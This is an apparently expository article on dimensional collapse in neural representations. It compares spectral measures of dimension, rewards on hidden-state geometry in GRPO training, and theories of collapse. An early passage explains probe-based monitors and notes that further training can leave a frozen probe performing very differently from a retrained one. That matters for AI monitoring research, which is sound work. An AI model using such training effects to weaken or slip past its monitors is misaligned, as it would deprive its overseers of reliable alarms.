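# Dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning and the effects of rewarding representation geometry

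## Representations, their spectrum and the measures of dimension

A neural network turns each input into vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these vectors often vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Researchers in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabelled data, call this dimensional collapse. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by reinforcement learning with a reward or penalty computed from how widely such vectors spread. How this training affects a model's representations, and the detectors that use them, is an open question. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because measures with "rank" in their names can order the same two networks in opposite ways.

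### Hidden states and their covariance

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the network computes one vector per token, called the token's hidden state or activation. The last token's vector at the last layer matters most for the output. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) points out that this vector determines the probabilities of the next token and has to combine information from the whole preceding text to do so.

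Take $N$ hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_N$ with $d$ coordinates each, stack them as the rows of a matrix $H$, and let $\mu$ be their mean. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_n-\mu)(h_n-\mu)^\top .$$

The variance of the hidden states along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the principal directions of the hidden states. They are perpendicular to each other, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The eigenvalues in descending order form the spectrum. The spectrum has two non-zero eigenvalues if the hidden states lie in a plane, and $d$ equal eigenvalues if their variance is the same in every direction. Most measures of dimension use only each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$.

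Some papers use singular values instead of eigenvalues. The singular values $s_i$ of the mean-subtracted matrix satisfy $\lambda_i=s_i^2/N$, so they are proportional to standard deviations, while the eigenvalues are variances. Using singular values can triple the measured dimension.

### Training methods, probes and monitors

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers are already in the data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes two common kinds of task for images: predicting masked patches, and mapping two altered views of one picture, such as cropped or recoloured versions, to similar representations. Methods that match two views are called joint-embedding methods. A network can match all views perfectly by mapping every picture to the same vector. This is called complete collapse, and joint-embedding methods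 include some mechanism to prevent it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a language model on problems where a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code with unit tests. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of response $i$, meaning how strongly training should favour it, is

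$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Training then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) gives the full objective, in which a clipping term limits the size of each update and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. The group's average reward replaces the separate value network trained in older methods.

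When a reward combines correctness with geometry, dividing by the standard deviation can give a small geometric bonus as much influence as correctness. If two of four responses are right, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four are right, correctness alone gives no signal, but a small geometric bonus that makes the rewards 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04 produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are similar in size to the advantages that separated right from wrong responses. Some papers omit the division. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) only subtracts the group mean, so the same bonus would yield advantages of at most 0.015 in magnitude.

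A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from hidden states, for example whether a sentence is true. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a score $w^\top h+b$ from the hidden state $h$. Its builders fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the network. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) notes that linear probing is the default way to evaluate a self-supervised network in vision research. The variance of the score across inputs is $w^\top\Sigma w$, so it depends directly on the spectrum of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

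A monitor is a probe or other detector that runs on a model in use and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Further training changes the model's hidden states. The operators can then keep the old probe (a frozen probe) or fit a new one on the new hidden states (a retrained probe), and the two can perform very differently.

### Five measures

Ordinary rank counts the non-zero eigenvalues. It is nearly useless on real data because noise and rounding make almost every eigenvalue slightly positive. Del Giudice (2020), writing for psychologists, explains the idea behind the alternatives. They replace the actual spectrum with an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance, and this number can be fractional.

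Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced effective rank for signal processing. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all non-zero singular values are equal. Rescaling or rotating the data does not change it. Roy and Vetterli wanted a smooth substitute for rank that numerical methods could optimize, and they minimized it in their test case, locating diffusive sources from tomographic measurements. Effective rank was therefore optimized from the start, though over a handful of physical parameters rather than the billions of weights in a language model.

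The participation ratio and the stable rank are simpler:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},\qquad
\mathrm{sr}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}=\frac{1}{p_1}.$$

Stable rank depends on the spectrum only through the share of the largest eigenvalue. All three belong to one family. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a matrix entropy with an adjustable order $q$,

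$$S_q=\frac{1}{1-q}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\,q},$$

and $\exp(S_q)$ is the effective rank as $q$ approaches 1, the participation ratio at $q=2$ and the stable rank as $q$ goes to infinity. The higher the order, the less the small eigenvalues count. It follows that on any one spectrum effective rank is at least as large as the participation ratio, which is at least as large as stable rank. They agree when the variance is equal in every direction that has any.

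Li and colleagues find that the eigenvalues of language models fall off roughly as $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, and they fit the power-law exponent $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ means slow decay and many dimensions in use. Unlike effective rank, the exponent does not grow with the width of the network. With $\alpha=1$ and 1,000 dimensions, effective rank is about 180, the participation ratio 34 and stable rank 7.5. With the same exponent and 4,000 dimensions, effective rank rises to about 425, while stable rank only reaches 8.9. A difference in effective rank between a small model and a large one is therefore partly due to their widths.

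Mean cosine similarity is a different sort of quantity. It averages the cosine of the angle over all pairs of hidden states:

$$\overline{\cos}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m<n}\frac{h_m^\top h_n}{\lVert h_m\rVert\,\lVert h_n\rVert}.$$

A mean cosine near 1 means that all the vectors point in almost the same direction, which is the usual sign of anisotropy, the concentration of vectors in few directions. But the measure mostly reflects how far the vectors' mean is from zero. Vectors spread evenly around zero within a four-dimensional subspace of a 4,000-dimensional space have a mean cosine near 0, although they use only a thousandth of the dimensions.

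### Two spectra, opposite rankings

Suppose spectrum A has one eigenvalue of 50 and fifty eigenvalues of 1, and spectrum B has four eigenvalues of 25. Both have a total variance of 100.

In A, one share is 0.5 and fifty are 0.01. The entropy is $0.5\ln 2+0.5\ln 100\approx 0.35+2.30=2.65$, and its exponential is 14.1. The sum of squared shares is $0.25+50\times0.0001=0.255$, so the participation ratio is 3.9. The largest share is 0.5, so the stable rank is 2. In B, every share is 0.25 and every measure gives 4.

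| Measure | Spectrum A | Spectrum B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 51 | 4 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 14.1 | 4 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 44.8 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 4 |

By effective rank A is far richer than B. By stable rank B is twice as rich as A, and by the participation ratio there is next to nothing between them. None of these results is a mistake. The fifty small directions of A supply 2.30 of its 2.65 units of entropy, but only 2% of its sum of squared shares, and stable rank registers them only as part of the total. (A power-law fit is no help on either spectrum, since neither follows a power law.)

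This disagreement matters when choosing a measure to reward. Suppose training merged A's fifty small directions into one with variance 50. Stable rank would still be 2, while effective rank would drop from 14.1 to 2. A reward on stable rank would therefore not penalize the loss of forty-nine directions, as long as the dominant direction kept its share of the variance. A reward on effective rank has a different weakness, because it encourages variance in many tiny directions whether or not they contain anything useful.

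The row for singular values comes from the same formula. The singular values of A are proportional to $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ once and 1 fifty times. Taking square roots reduces the dominant share from 50% to about 12% and raises the effective rank to 44.8. Roy and Vetterli (2007) defined their measure on the singular values of an arbitrary matrix, so it can be applied to either the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, or the data matrix. For A, the covariance matrix gives 14.1 and the data matrix gives 44.8. Garrido and colleagues use the data matrix and Li and colleagues use the covariance matrix, but both groups call the result RankMe.

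This confusion led Skean and colleagues to state a false theorem, that the singular-value version of effective rank is a lower bound on the exponential of their order-1 entropy, which uses eigenvalues. Spectrum A is a counterexample, with an effective rank of 44.8 and an entropy exponential of 14.1. Effective rank is an upper bound, because squaring the singular values makes their distribution more concentrated and so lowers its entropy. The proof wrongly assumes that the singular values and their squares can both sum to one, which is possible only for a matrix of rank one. Their measurements do not depend on the theorem.

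### Which matrix, and with or without its mean

The measures also depend on whether one subtracts the mean first. Without the subtraction, one analyses $\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$ instead of $\Sigma$, and a large shared mean appears as one large eigenvalue. Suppose the 50 in spectrum A comes entirely from an offset common to all hidden states, with no variation along it. (If the vectors all have the same length, their mean cosine similarity before the subtraction is about 0.5.) Subtracting the mean leaves fifty equal eigenvalues and does not change the differences between inputs. Yet effective rank rises from 14.1 to 50 and stable rank from 2 to 50, and A then scores higher than B on every measure.

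*SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) uses stable rank as a reward and describes it as the total variance divided by the variance along the dominant direction. However, its formula uses the hidden states as they are, with no mention of subtracting their mean, and without that subtraction the quantities are not variances. A high score may therefore mean that the hidden states of a response's tokens vary in many directions, or only that their mean is smaller.

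The choice of rows matters even more. A response matrix holds the hidden states of all tokens in one response, while a dataset matrix holds one hidden state per input, over many inputs. If a model's every response passes through the same ten directions and ends at the same point, its response matrices have ten dimensions, but its dataset matrix of last-token states has no variance. If the hidden state instead stays fixed throughout each response but differs from prompt to prompt, each response matrix has a single direction, but the dataset matrix can fill the space. Dimensional collapse in the self-supervised literature concerns the dataset matrix, whereas several of the rewards for language models use the response matrix, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other without an argument.

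Skean and colleagues do offer such an argument. They call the two quantities prompt entropy and dataset entropy (using each prompt's mean token vector as its row) and state that dataset entropy grows faster when prompt entropy is maximal than when it is minimal. The theorem assumes random Gaussian inputs and a model that commutes with rotations, conditions that are far from language. It also fails under its own assumptions, because the proof omits the division by the trace that their definition of entropy includes. With the division restored, the prompt means are random points on a sphere in both cases and have the same dataset entropy.

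Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, measured effective rank over the dataset and within single responses during the same GRPO runs. Over the dataset, effective rank rose together with validation scores. Within single responses the relationship was less consistent, and a high effective rank sometimes went with wrong answers.

A response of $T$ tokens gives a matrix with $T$ rows, so its rank is at most $T$, or $T-1$ after subtracting the mean, and longer responses can reach higher values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, compute effective rank in sliding windows of 64 tokens and reward the lowest value, which fixes the limit at 63 for any response with at least one full window. Sample size also biases values below this limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations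 from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is very inaccurate in small samples, and that the existing measures of global dimensionality all change with the number of rows and columns. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images to get a stable estimate. A single response has perhaps a few hundred neighbouring tokens from one text, in a space of thousands of dimensions. Its score can still rank responses of similar length, but it is a weak estimate of how many dimensions the model uses.

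Measured dimension also varies with depth. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the order-1 matrix entropy of Llama-3.1-8B starts high at the first layer, drops sharply and climbs to a peak around layer 27. Qwen3-4B follows a similar pattern, with its peak at layer 28. Skean and colleagues found a similar dip halfway through the layers of Pythia, a family of next-token prediction models, but hardly any in BERT, which uses context from both directions. Comparing the ranks of two models therefore means little unless the layers correspond.

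The works that matter most for the rest of the argument differ on nearly all of these choices:

| Work | Name of the measure | Rows of the matrix | Values | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | RankMe | many images | singular values | not in the formula |
| Li and colleagues | RankMe | last tokens of many texts | eigenvalues | yes |
| Gan and colleagues | effective rank | a fixed store of a web agent's hidden states | eigenvalues | yes |
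| Wang and colleagues | effective rank | tokens of one response, in windows | eigenvalues | yes |
| Tang and Yang | stable rank | tokens of one response | squared singular values | not in the formula |

The names of these measures are used inconsistently. Wang and colleagues introduce effective rank as "also known as Stable Rank" and as an entropy of singular values, but then define it by the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For spectrum A, these three descriptions give 2, 44.8 and 14.1 respectively. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the number of directions needed to hold 95% of the total, which would be 46 for A and 4 for B. The paper applies this measure to the covariance of gradients, and warns that for its larger models, with only 200 samples each, the leading directions did not reproduce when the sample was split in half.

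Other papers on reinforcement learning use the same vocabulary for objects that are not representations. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "rank collapse" to describe the gradient. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, and the paper derives from this that the gradient has rank 2 regardless of group size. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, study the rank-1 components of weight matrices and attribute most of the gain in reasoning to them. A low-rank change to the weights can leave the spectrum of the hidden states almost unchanged, flatten it or concentrate it, so neither finding shows that RLVR makes a model's representations low-dimensional.

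## Theory of why trained representations lose dimensions

Training can reduce the number of dimensions a network's representations use, even when no term in the loss refers to dimensions. The most detailed explanations concern contrastive learning, a joint-embedding method that also pushes the representations of different pictures apart. Most of these explanations are derived for linear networks, whose training equations can be solved. Two further theories, one about attention and one about the output layer, apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

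### What the contrastive loss leaves open

Take a batch of $N$ pictures, and let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be the network's output vectors, or embeddings, for two views of picture $i$. The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, analyse it in the form

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2}} .$$

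Each fraction is the probability that a classifier would give to the right partner of $z_i$ if it treated closer embeddings as more likely partners. Under complete collapse, every exponential equals 1 and the loss per picture is $\ln N$, which is no better than guessing. The loss is lower when the two views of each picture are closer together than views of different pictures, so complete collapse is not a minimum.

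The InfoNCE loss depends only on distances between embeddings, so it can be close to zero even when all the embeddings lie on a line. Suppose both views of picture $i$ land at position $10i$. Each neighbouring picture then adds only $e^{-50}$ to the denominator, and the loss is practically zero. InfoNCE also doesn't push embeddings out of a subspace that they already occupy, because the gradient on each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings. Variance regularization, by contrast, penalizes low variance directly. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, several of the 128 singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix dropped to almost zero.

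Most methods scale the embeddings to unit length and compare them by cosine. If the embeddings collapse onto a line, they can take only two positions, so the loss is poor. Yet *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proves that the gradient there is zero. Turning a vector changes its cosine with another vector, to first order, only if the other has a component perpendicular to it, and vectors on the same line have none. The zero gradient does not show that training reaches this state. The paper attributes the collapse to a large learning rate, which makes the repulsion between pictures overshoot and shift the mean of the embeddings. At a learning rate of 1, its embeddings collapsed onto one dimension. The derivations of Jing and colleagues cannot capture this effect because they assume infinitesimally small steps.

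### Augmentation that outweighs the data

The simplest model in Jing and colleagues is a single linear layer, $z=Wx$, with augmentation as added noise. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be picture $j$'s share of the denominator for picture $i$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ the share of the right partner. Differentiating the loss and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1,$$

$$\hat\Sigma_0=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top,\qquad
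\hat\Sigma_1=\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^\top .$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the data and comes from pushing pictures apart, while $\hat\Sigma_1$ is a weighted covariance of the augmentation and comes from pulling views together. The weights in the two sums have the same total, so a direction shrinks when, on weighted average, a picture's two views differ more along it than the picture differs from those it is contrasted with.

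If $X$ stays constant, the solution is $W(t)=W(0)e^{Xt}$. Suppose the weighted data variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the weighted augmentation variance is 2 in both. Then $X$ is diagonal with entries $4-2=2$ and $1-2=-1$. The column of $W$ for the high-variance direction grows as $e^{2t}$, and the column for the low-variance direction shrinks as $e^{-t}$. If $W$ starts as the identity and the unweighted input variances are also in the ratio 4 to 1, the effective rank of the embeddings falls from 1.65 to 1.005 by $t=1$.

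The effective rank can fall this far even without strong augmentation. If the augmentation variance is reduced to 0.5, both directions grow, as $e^{3.5t}$ and $e^{0.5t}$, but their ratio is still $e^{3t}$, so the effective rank drops to the same 1.005. When Jing and colleagues say that a single layer keeps its dimensions under weak augmentation, they mean that no direction vanishes in absolute terms, but measures based on each direction's share of the variance, such as effective rank, can still collapse.

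The weak point of the derivation is that it holds $X$ constant, although the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on $W$. As training separates the pictures, $\alpha_{ii}$ approaches 1, both matrices shrink toward zero and the growth stops. The shares can even determine whether a direction grows or shrinks. Early in training, when the weights are small, all shares are about $1/N$. If both views are noisy copies of the picture, with data covariance $S$ and augmentation covariance $A$, then the difference between views of two different pictures has covariance $2S+2A$, and the difference between two views of one picture has covariance $2A$. The augmentation terms cancel, so $X$ is proportional to $S$ and no direction shrinks, however strong the noise. Collapse by this route can begin only once the shares concentrate on pictures that already lie close together. Jing and colleagues did see singular values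 vanish in a simulation with a 16-by-16 weight matrix and strong noise in half of the input directions.

A language model that learns to predict the next token has no augmented views, so this mechanism has no direct counterpart in it.

### Layers that reinforce each other

A second linear layer brings in a cause of collapse that has nothing to do with augmentation. For $z=W_2W_1x$ the same calculation gives

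$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top W_2W_1X,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=W_2W_1XW_1^\top .$$

It follows that $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ never changes during training. As the weights grow, this fixed difference matters less and less, so $W_1W_1^\top\approx W_2^\top W_2$. The output directions of $W_1$ then line up with the input directions of $W_2$, and each singular value $\sigma_1$ of $W_1$ has a partner $\sigma_2$ in $W_2$. With $v$ the corresponding input direction and $c=v^\top Xv$,

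$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=c\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2 .$$

When the paired singular values $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are equal, their product $s=\sigma_1\sigma_2$ obeys $ds/dt=2cs^2$. In a single layer, the growth rate is proportional to the singular value, so two directions with the same $c$ keep their ratio. Here the growth rate is proportional to the square of the product, so the ratio of the larger product to the smaller one increases. For example, if $c=\tfrac12$ in two directions whose products start at 1 and 0.5, the products reach 10 and 0.91 at $t=0.9$, and their ratio rises from 2 to 11. A single layer with the same $c$ and starting values would reach 1.57 and 0.78.

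Neither direction shrinks in this example. Jing and colleagues conclude that the covariance "becomes low-rank", but their equations show only that small singular values fall behind. The alignment theorem also has demanding conditions: $X$ must stay positive definite, the product $W_2W_1$ must never be zero, and the singular values must be distinct. In the proof, Jing and colleagues infer that the weights grow without limit from the fact that they always grow. This does not follow, since $X$ can approach zero as the loss falls. In the paper's simulations, however, the layers do align and the smallest singular values do lag.

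Depth strengthens the effect. *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to $K$-layer networks that process graphs and have no activation functions. In the notation used here, the product of the singular values grows at a rate proportional to $s^{3-2/K}$. The exponent is 1 for one layer and 2 for two layers, and approaches 3 for very deep networks. In simulations by Jing and colleagues, adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, and inserting ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, between the layers changed little.

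Part of this applies to transformers too. The conservation law holds for any loss that depends on two matrices only through their product. Each attention head's value and output matrices are such a pair, because there is no nonlinearity between them. The tendency towards a few dominant singular values could therefore also arise in attention heads, although the usual adaptive optimizers and weight decay both break the exact law. A low-rank product would still not make the hidden states low-dimensional, because a transformer adds each layer's input to its output.

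Trained image networks fit the two-layer model only partly. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders trained with and without a projector, a small network placed between the encoder and the loss and usually discarded after training. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer lost dimensions on all three image datasets, but the spectrum of the layer before it hardly changed. If $W_1W_1^\top\approx W_2^\top W_2$ held in these encoders, a direction that was weak in the last layer would also be weak in the previous one. Manna and colleagues criticize the earlier analysis for being limited to toy examples, but their own theory also leaves out activations, normalization and skip connections. They prove that if a layer's input varies in every direction, its output loses a direction $p$ exactly when $W^\top p=0$.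 This fact of linear algebra locates the loss of dimensions in the last layer's weights but does not explain why training produces such weights.

### Why a nonlinear projector might help

Jing and colleagues concede that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the encoder. (It did lead them to DirectCLR, which drops the projector and applies the loss to part of the representation.) Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, looks instead at the curvature of the loss around a collapsed state. For a projector $h$ with Jacobian $J$, the curvature with respect to the representation is

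$$H_{\text{eff}}=J^\top(\nabla_h^2L)J+\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\nabla^2h_i .$$

For losses such as squared error, the term with $J$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any downhill direction out of the collapsed state must come from the sum, which contains the projector's own curvature. That sum is zero for a linear projector and zero almost everywhere for a ReLU projector. With a smooth nonlinear projector, the sum generically has negative eigenvalues, and the collapsed state becomes a saddle point that gradient descent can escape.

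The proof assumes that the projector adapts much faster than the encoder and that some gradient remains at the collapsed state. Chaudhry tracked the curvature in a small image network without batch normalization, which rescales each feature across a batch. With a smooth activation, the variance of a nearly collapsed representation began to recover just as a negative eigenvalue appeared. With ReLU and small step sizes, the network stayed collapsed. ReLU projectors still work in ordinary training, which Chaudhry attributes to batch normalization and finite step sizes. Although Chaudhry uses the term "dimensional collapse", the instability theorem is about complete collapse.

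Another theorem in the paper shows that if a linear projector has rank $k$ and the optimizer steadily shrinks directions that do not help the loss, the encoder's representation ends up with rank at most $k$. The proof assumes this shrinkage, whereas Jing and colleagues try to derive the imbalance between directions from the gradient.

### Learning without negative pairs

Some joint-embedding methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, never push the representations of different images apart. They train an online network and a small predictor so that the prediction from one view of an image matches a target network's output for another view. The target network is the online network itself in SimSiam and a slow moving average of the online network in BYOL. Complete collapse would minimize the loss, yet both methods learn useful representations.

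Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain this with linear networks. Both methods use a stop-gradient, meaning that each update treats the target's output as a fixed number. Without it, the SimSiam weights $W$, written as one long vector $w$, obey $dw/dt=-Hw$ with

$$H=A\otimes(W_p^\top W_p+I)+S\otimes(W_p-I)^\top(W_p-I)+\eta I .$$

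Here $W_p$ is the predictor, $\eta$ is the weight decay, and $S$ and $A$ are again the data and augmentation covariances. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ combines two matrices into one that acts on $w$. Every term of $H$ can only shrink the weights, and if the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above some positive number, $W$ goes to zero. Removing the predictor also sends $W$ to zero. With both the predictor and the stop-gradient in place, the target's output adds a term that makes the weights grow.

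To see what happens to individual directions, Tian and colleagues assume that data and augmentation have equal variance in every direction, that the predictor is symmetric and that the target is proportional to the online network. Each direction then evolves separately. With data variance 1, augmentation variance $\sigma^2$ and the target equal to the online network, the predictor's weight $p$ along a direction eventually follows

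$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta p ,$$

and the variance of the representation in that direction is proportional to $p^2$. Take $\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0.08$. The equation has fixed points at 0, 0.1 and 0.4, of which 0 and 0.4 are stable. A direction that starts above 0.1 settles at 0.4, and one that starts below 0.1 dies out. If the weight decay exceeds 0.125, they all die out.

The same equation explains both how these methods avoid complete collapse and why they may still lose dimensions. Directions with the same data variance can end up different only because they started differently. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a ResNet-18 encoder, some eigenvalues of the representation grew while others shrank towards zero, even though this network violates most of the theory's assumptions. They also used the theory to compute a linear predictor from these eigenvalues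 instead of training it. On ImageNet, this method reached 72.4% accuracy after 300 epochs, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) studies when collapse begins, using a model without a network. The embeddings themselves move, and each sample's vector and a learnable vector for its class attract each other. The classes stay apart if every sample fits its class, but a small fraction of "frustrated" samples, which cannot be fitted consistently, slowly draws the class vectors together. In networks trained with the same loss on two image datasets, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. Adding a linear projector and a stop-gradient kept the classes apart in a 200-epoch run on handwritten digits.

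The formula for $H$ reconciles this with Tian and colleagues' result that removing the stop-gradient is enough to cause collapse. With no augmentation, no weight decay and $W_p=I$, every term of $H$ is zero, so the weights do not change. In both models, apart from weight decay, the force that shrinks the representation comes from mismatches the network cannot remove, either between augmented views or between samples and their classes.

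### Attention pulls tokens together

Attention can also reduce rank, but that of the response matrix rather than the dataset matrix. The effect comes from the architecture, with no training involved. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, study a stack of self-attention layers with everything else removed. One attention head computes

$$H_{\text{new}}=PHW_V,\qquad P=\operatorname{softmax}\big(HW_{QK}H^\top/\sqrt{d_{qk}}\big),$$

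where the rows of $H$ are the tokens' hidden states, $W_V$ and $W_{QK}$ are weight matrices and $d_{qk}$ is the width of the head's queries and keys. Each row of $P$ contains positive weights that sum to one, so every token's new vector is a weighted average over all tokens, transformed by $W_V$.

Averaging makes tokens more alike, and here the process accelerates. Write $H=\mathbf 1m^\top+R$, where $m$ is a vector common to all tokens and $R$ contains their differences. The softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row of scores. What remains is a part that is the same for every token plus $RW_{QK}R^\top$, which is of second order in the differences. Once the tokens are similar, they all attend to the sequence with nearly the same weights and receive nearly the same average. The remaining deviation multiplies $R$ once more and is therefore of third order. If $r_l$ measures the size of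 $R$ after layer $l$, and $\beta$ bounds the weights, then

$$r_{l+1}\le\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,r_l^3 .$$

If the constant is 1 and the differences start at 0.5, the bounds for the next three layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007. If the differences start at 2, the bounds grow to 8, 512 and about 134 million. The theorem therefore guarantees collapse only if the weights are small or the tokens are already similar, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside those conditions.

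In real transformers, skip connections and MLP blocks can counteract this loss of differences between tokens. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the original differences can pass through any number of layers unchanged. The paper proves only that this happens for some weights, such as $W_V=0$ in every layer, and leaves a tight lower bound for transformers with skip connections as an open problem. The MLP blocks, which process each token separately, can enlarge differences. Their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance, multiplies the constant in the bound.

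Dong and colleagues tested BERT, Albert and XLNet on 128-token excerpts of biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the token representations converged within a few layers, before and after training. The MLPs did not prevent this convergence, but they were receiving inputs unlike any from training, so the result is weak evidence about their effect in an intact model.

The paper also concludes that layer normalization plays no role, but its formula rescales each feature across the tokens, whereas transformers usually rescale each token's vector across its features. Neither kind of normalization can separate identical tokens, but normalization can change how fast nearly identical tokens converge, and the paper's rank argument does not cover this effect.

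A trained language model has skip connections and MLPs in every block, so the theorem does not predict that its tokens become identical. It usually also has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token then attends only to itself, and tokens with equal scores no longer receive equal weights, so the cubic bound does not apply directly. Only the qualitative result carries over, which is that attention tends to make the tokens of one text more alike while other components offset this. A reward for the spread of a response matrix, like the stable-rank reward of Tang and Yang, affects the balance between these two effects.

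### How much rank the output layer needs

The remaining argument instead gives a reason why a language model should need many dimensions. The model takes the dot product of its last hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. For $N$ contexts and $V$ tokens, the logits form the matrix $HW^\top$, where the $N\times d$ matrix $H$ contains the hidden states and the $V\times d$ matrix $W$ contains the token vectors. The rank of $HW^\top$ is at most $d$, and lower if the hidden states span fewer than $d$ dimensions.

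When a language model computes its logits as inner products of $d$-dimensional context and word vectors, the matrix of logits across contexts has rank at most $d$. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, compare this rank with that of the matrix $M$ of true log-probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits of one context doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and such constants change the rank by at most 1. So if $d<\operatorname{rank}(M)-1$, no choice of weights gives the right probabilities in every context. This softmax bottleneck applies to any network that ends in such a layer, including a trained transformer.

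Whether the limit on rank matters depends on the rank of $M$, which nobody can measure. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that natural language has high rank because probabilities depend on context in too many ways for a few hundred basic patterns to capture. To test this indirectly, they averaged several softmax distributions, which removes the limit. This reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, with slightly fewer parameters.

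*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that the limit is weaker than it looks. High rank is necessary to get every token's probability right, but two dimensions are enough to pick the most likely next token and give it its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size $V$. If the tokens' output vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and the hidden state points at the desired one, lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability continuously from $1/V$ towards 1.

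According to Godey and Artzi, the greater problem is in training. The loss produces a gradient with $V$ components, and the output layer reduces it to $d$ components before it reaches the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the part lost in this step has 95–99% of the gradient's norm. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the surviving part has 14–31% of the norm, not 1–5%. This is in line with the cosine similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper measures.

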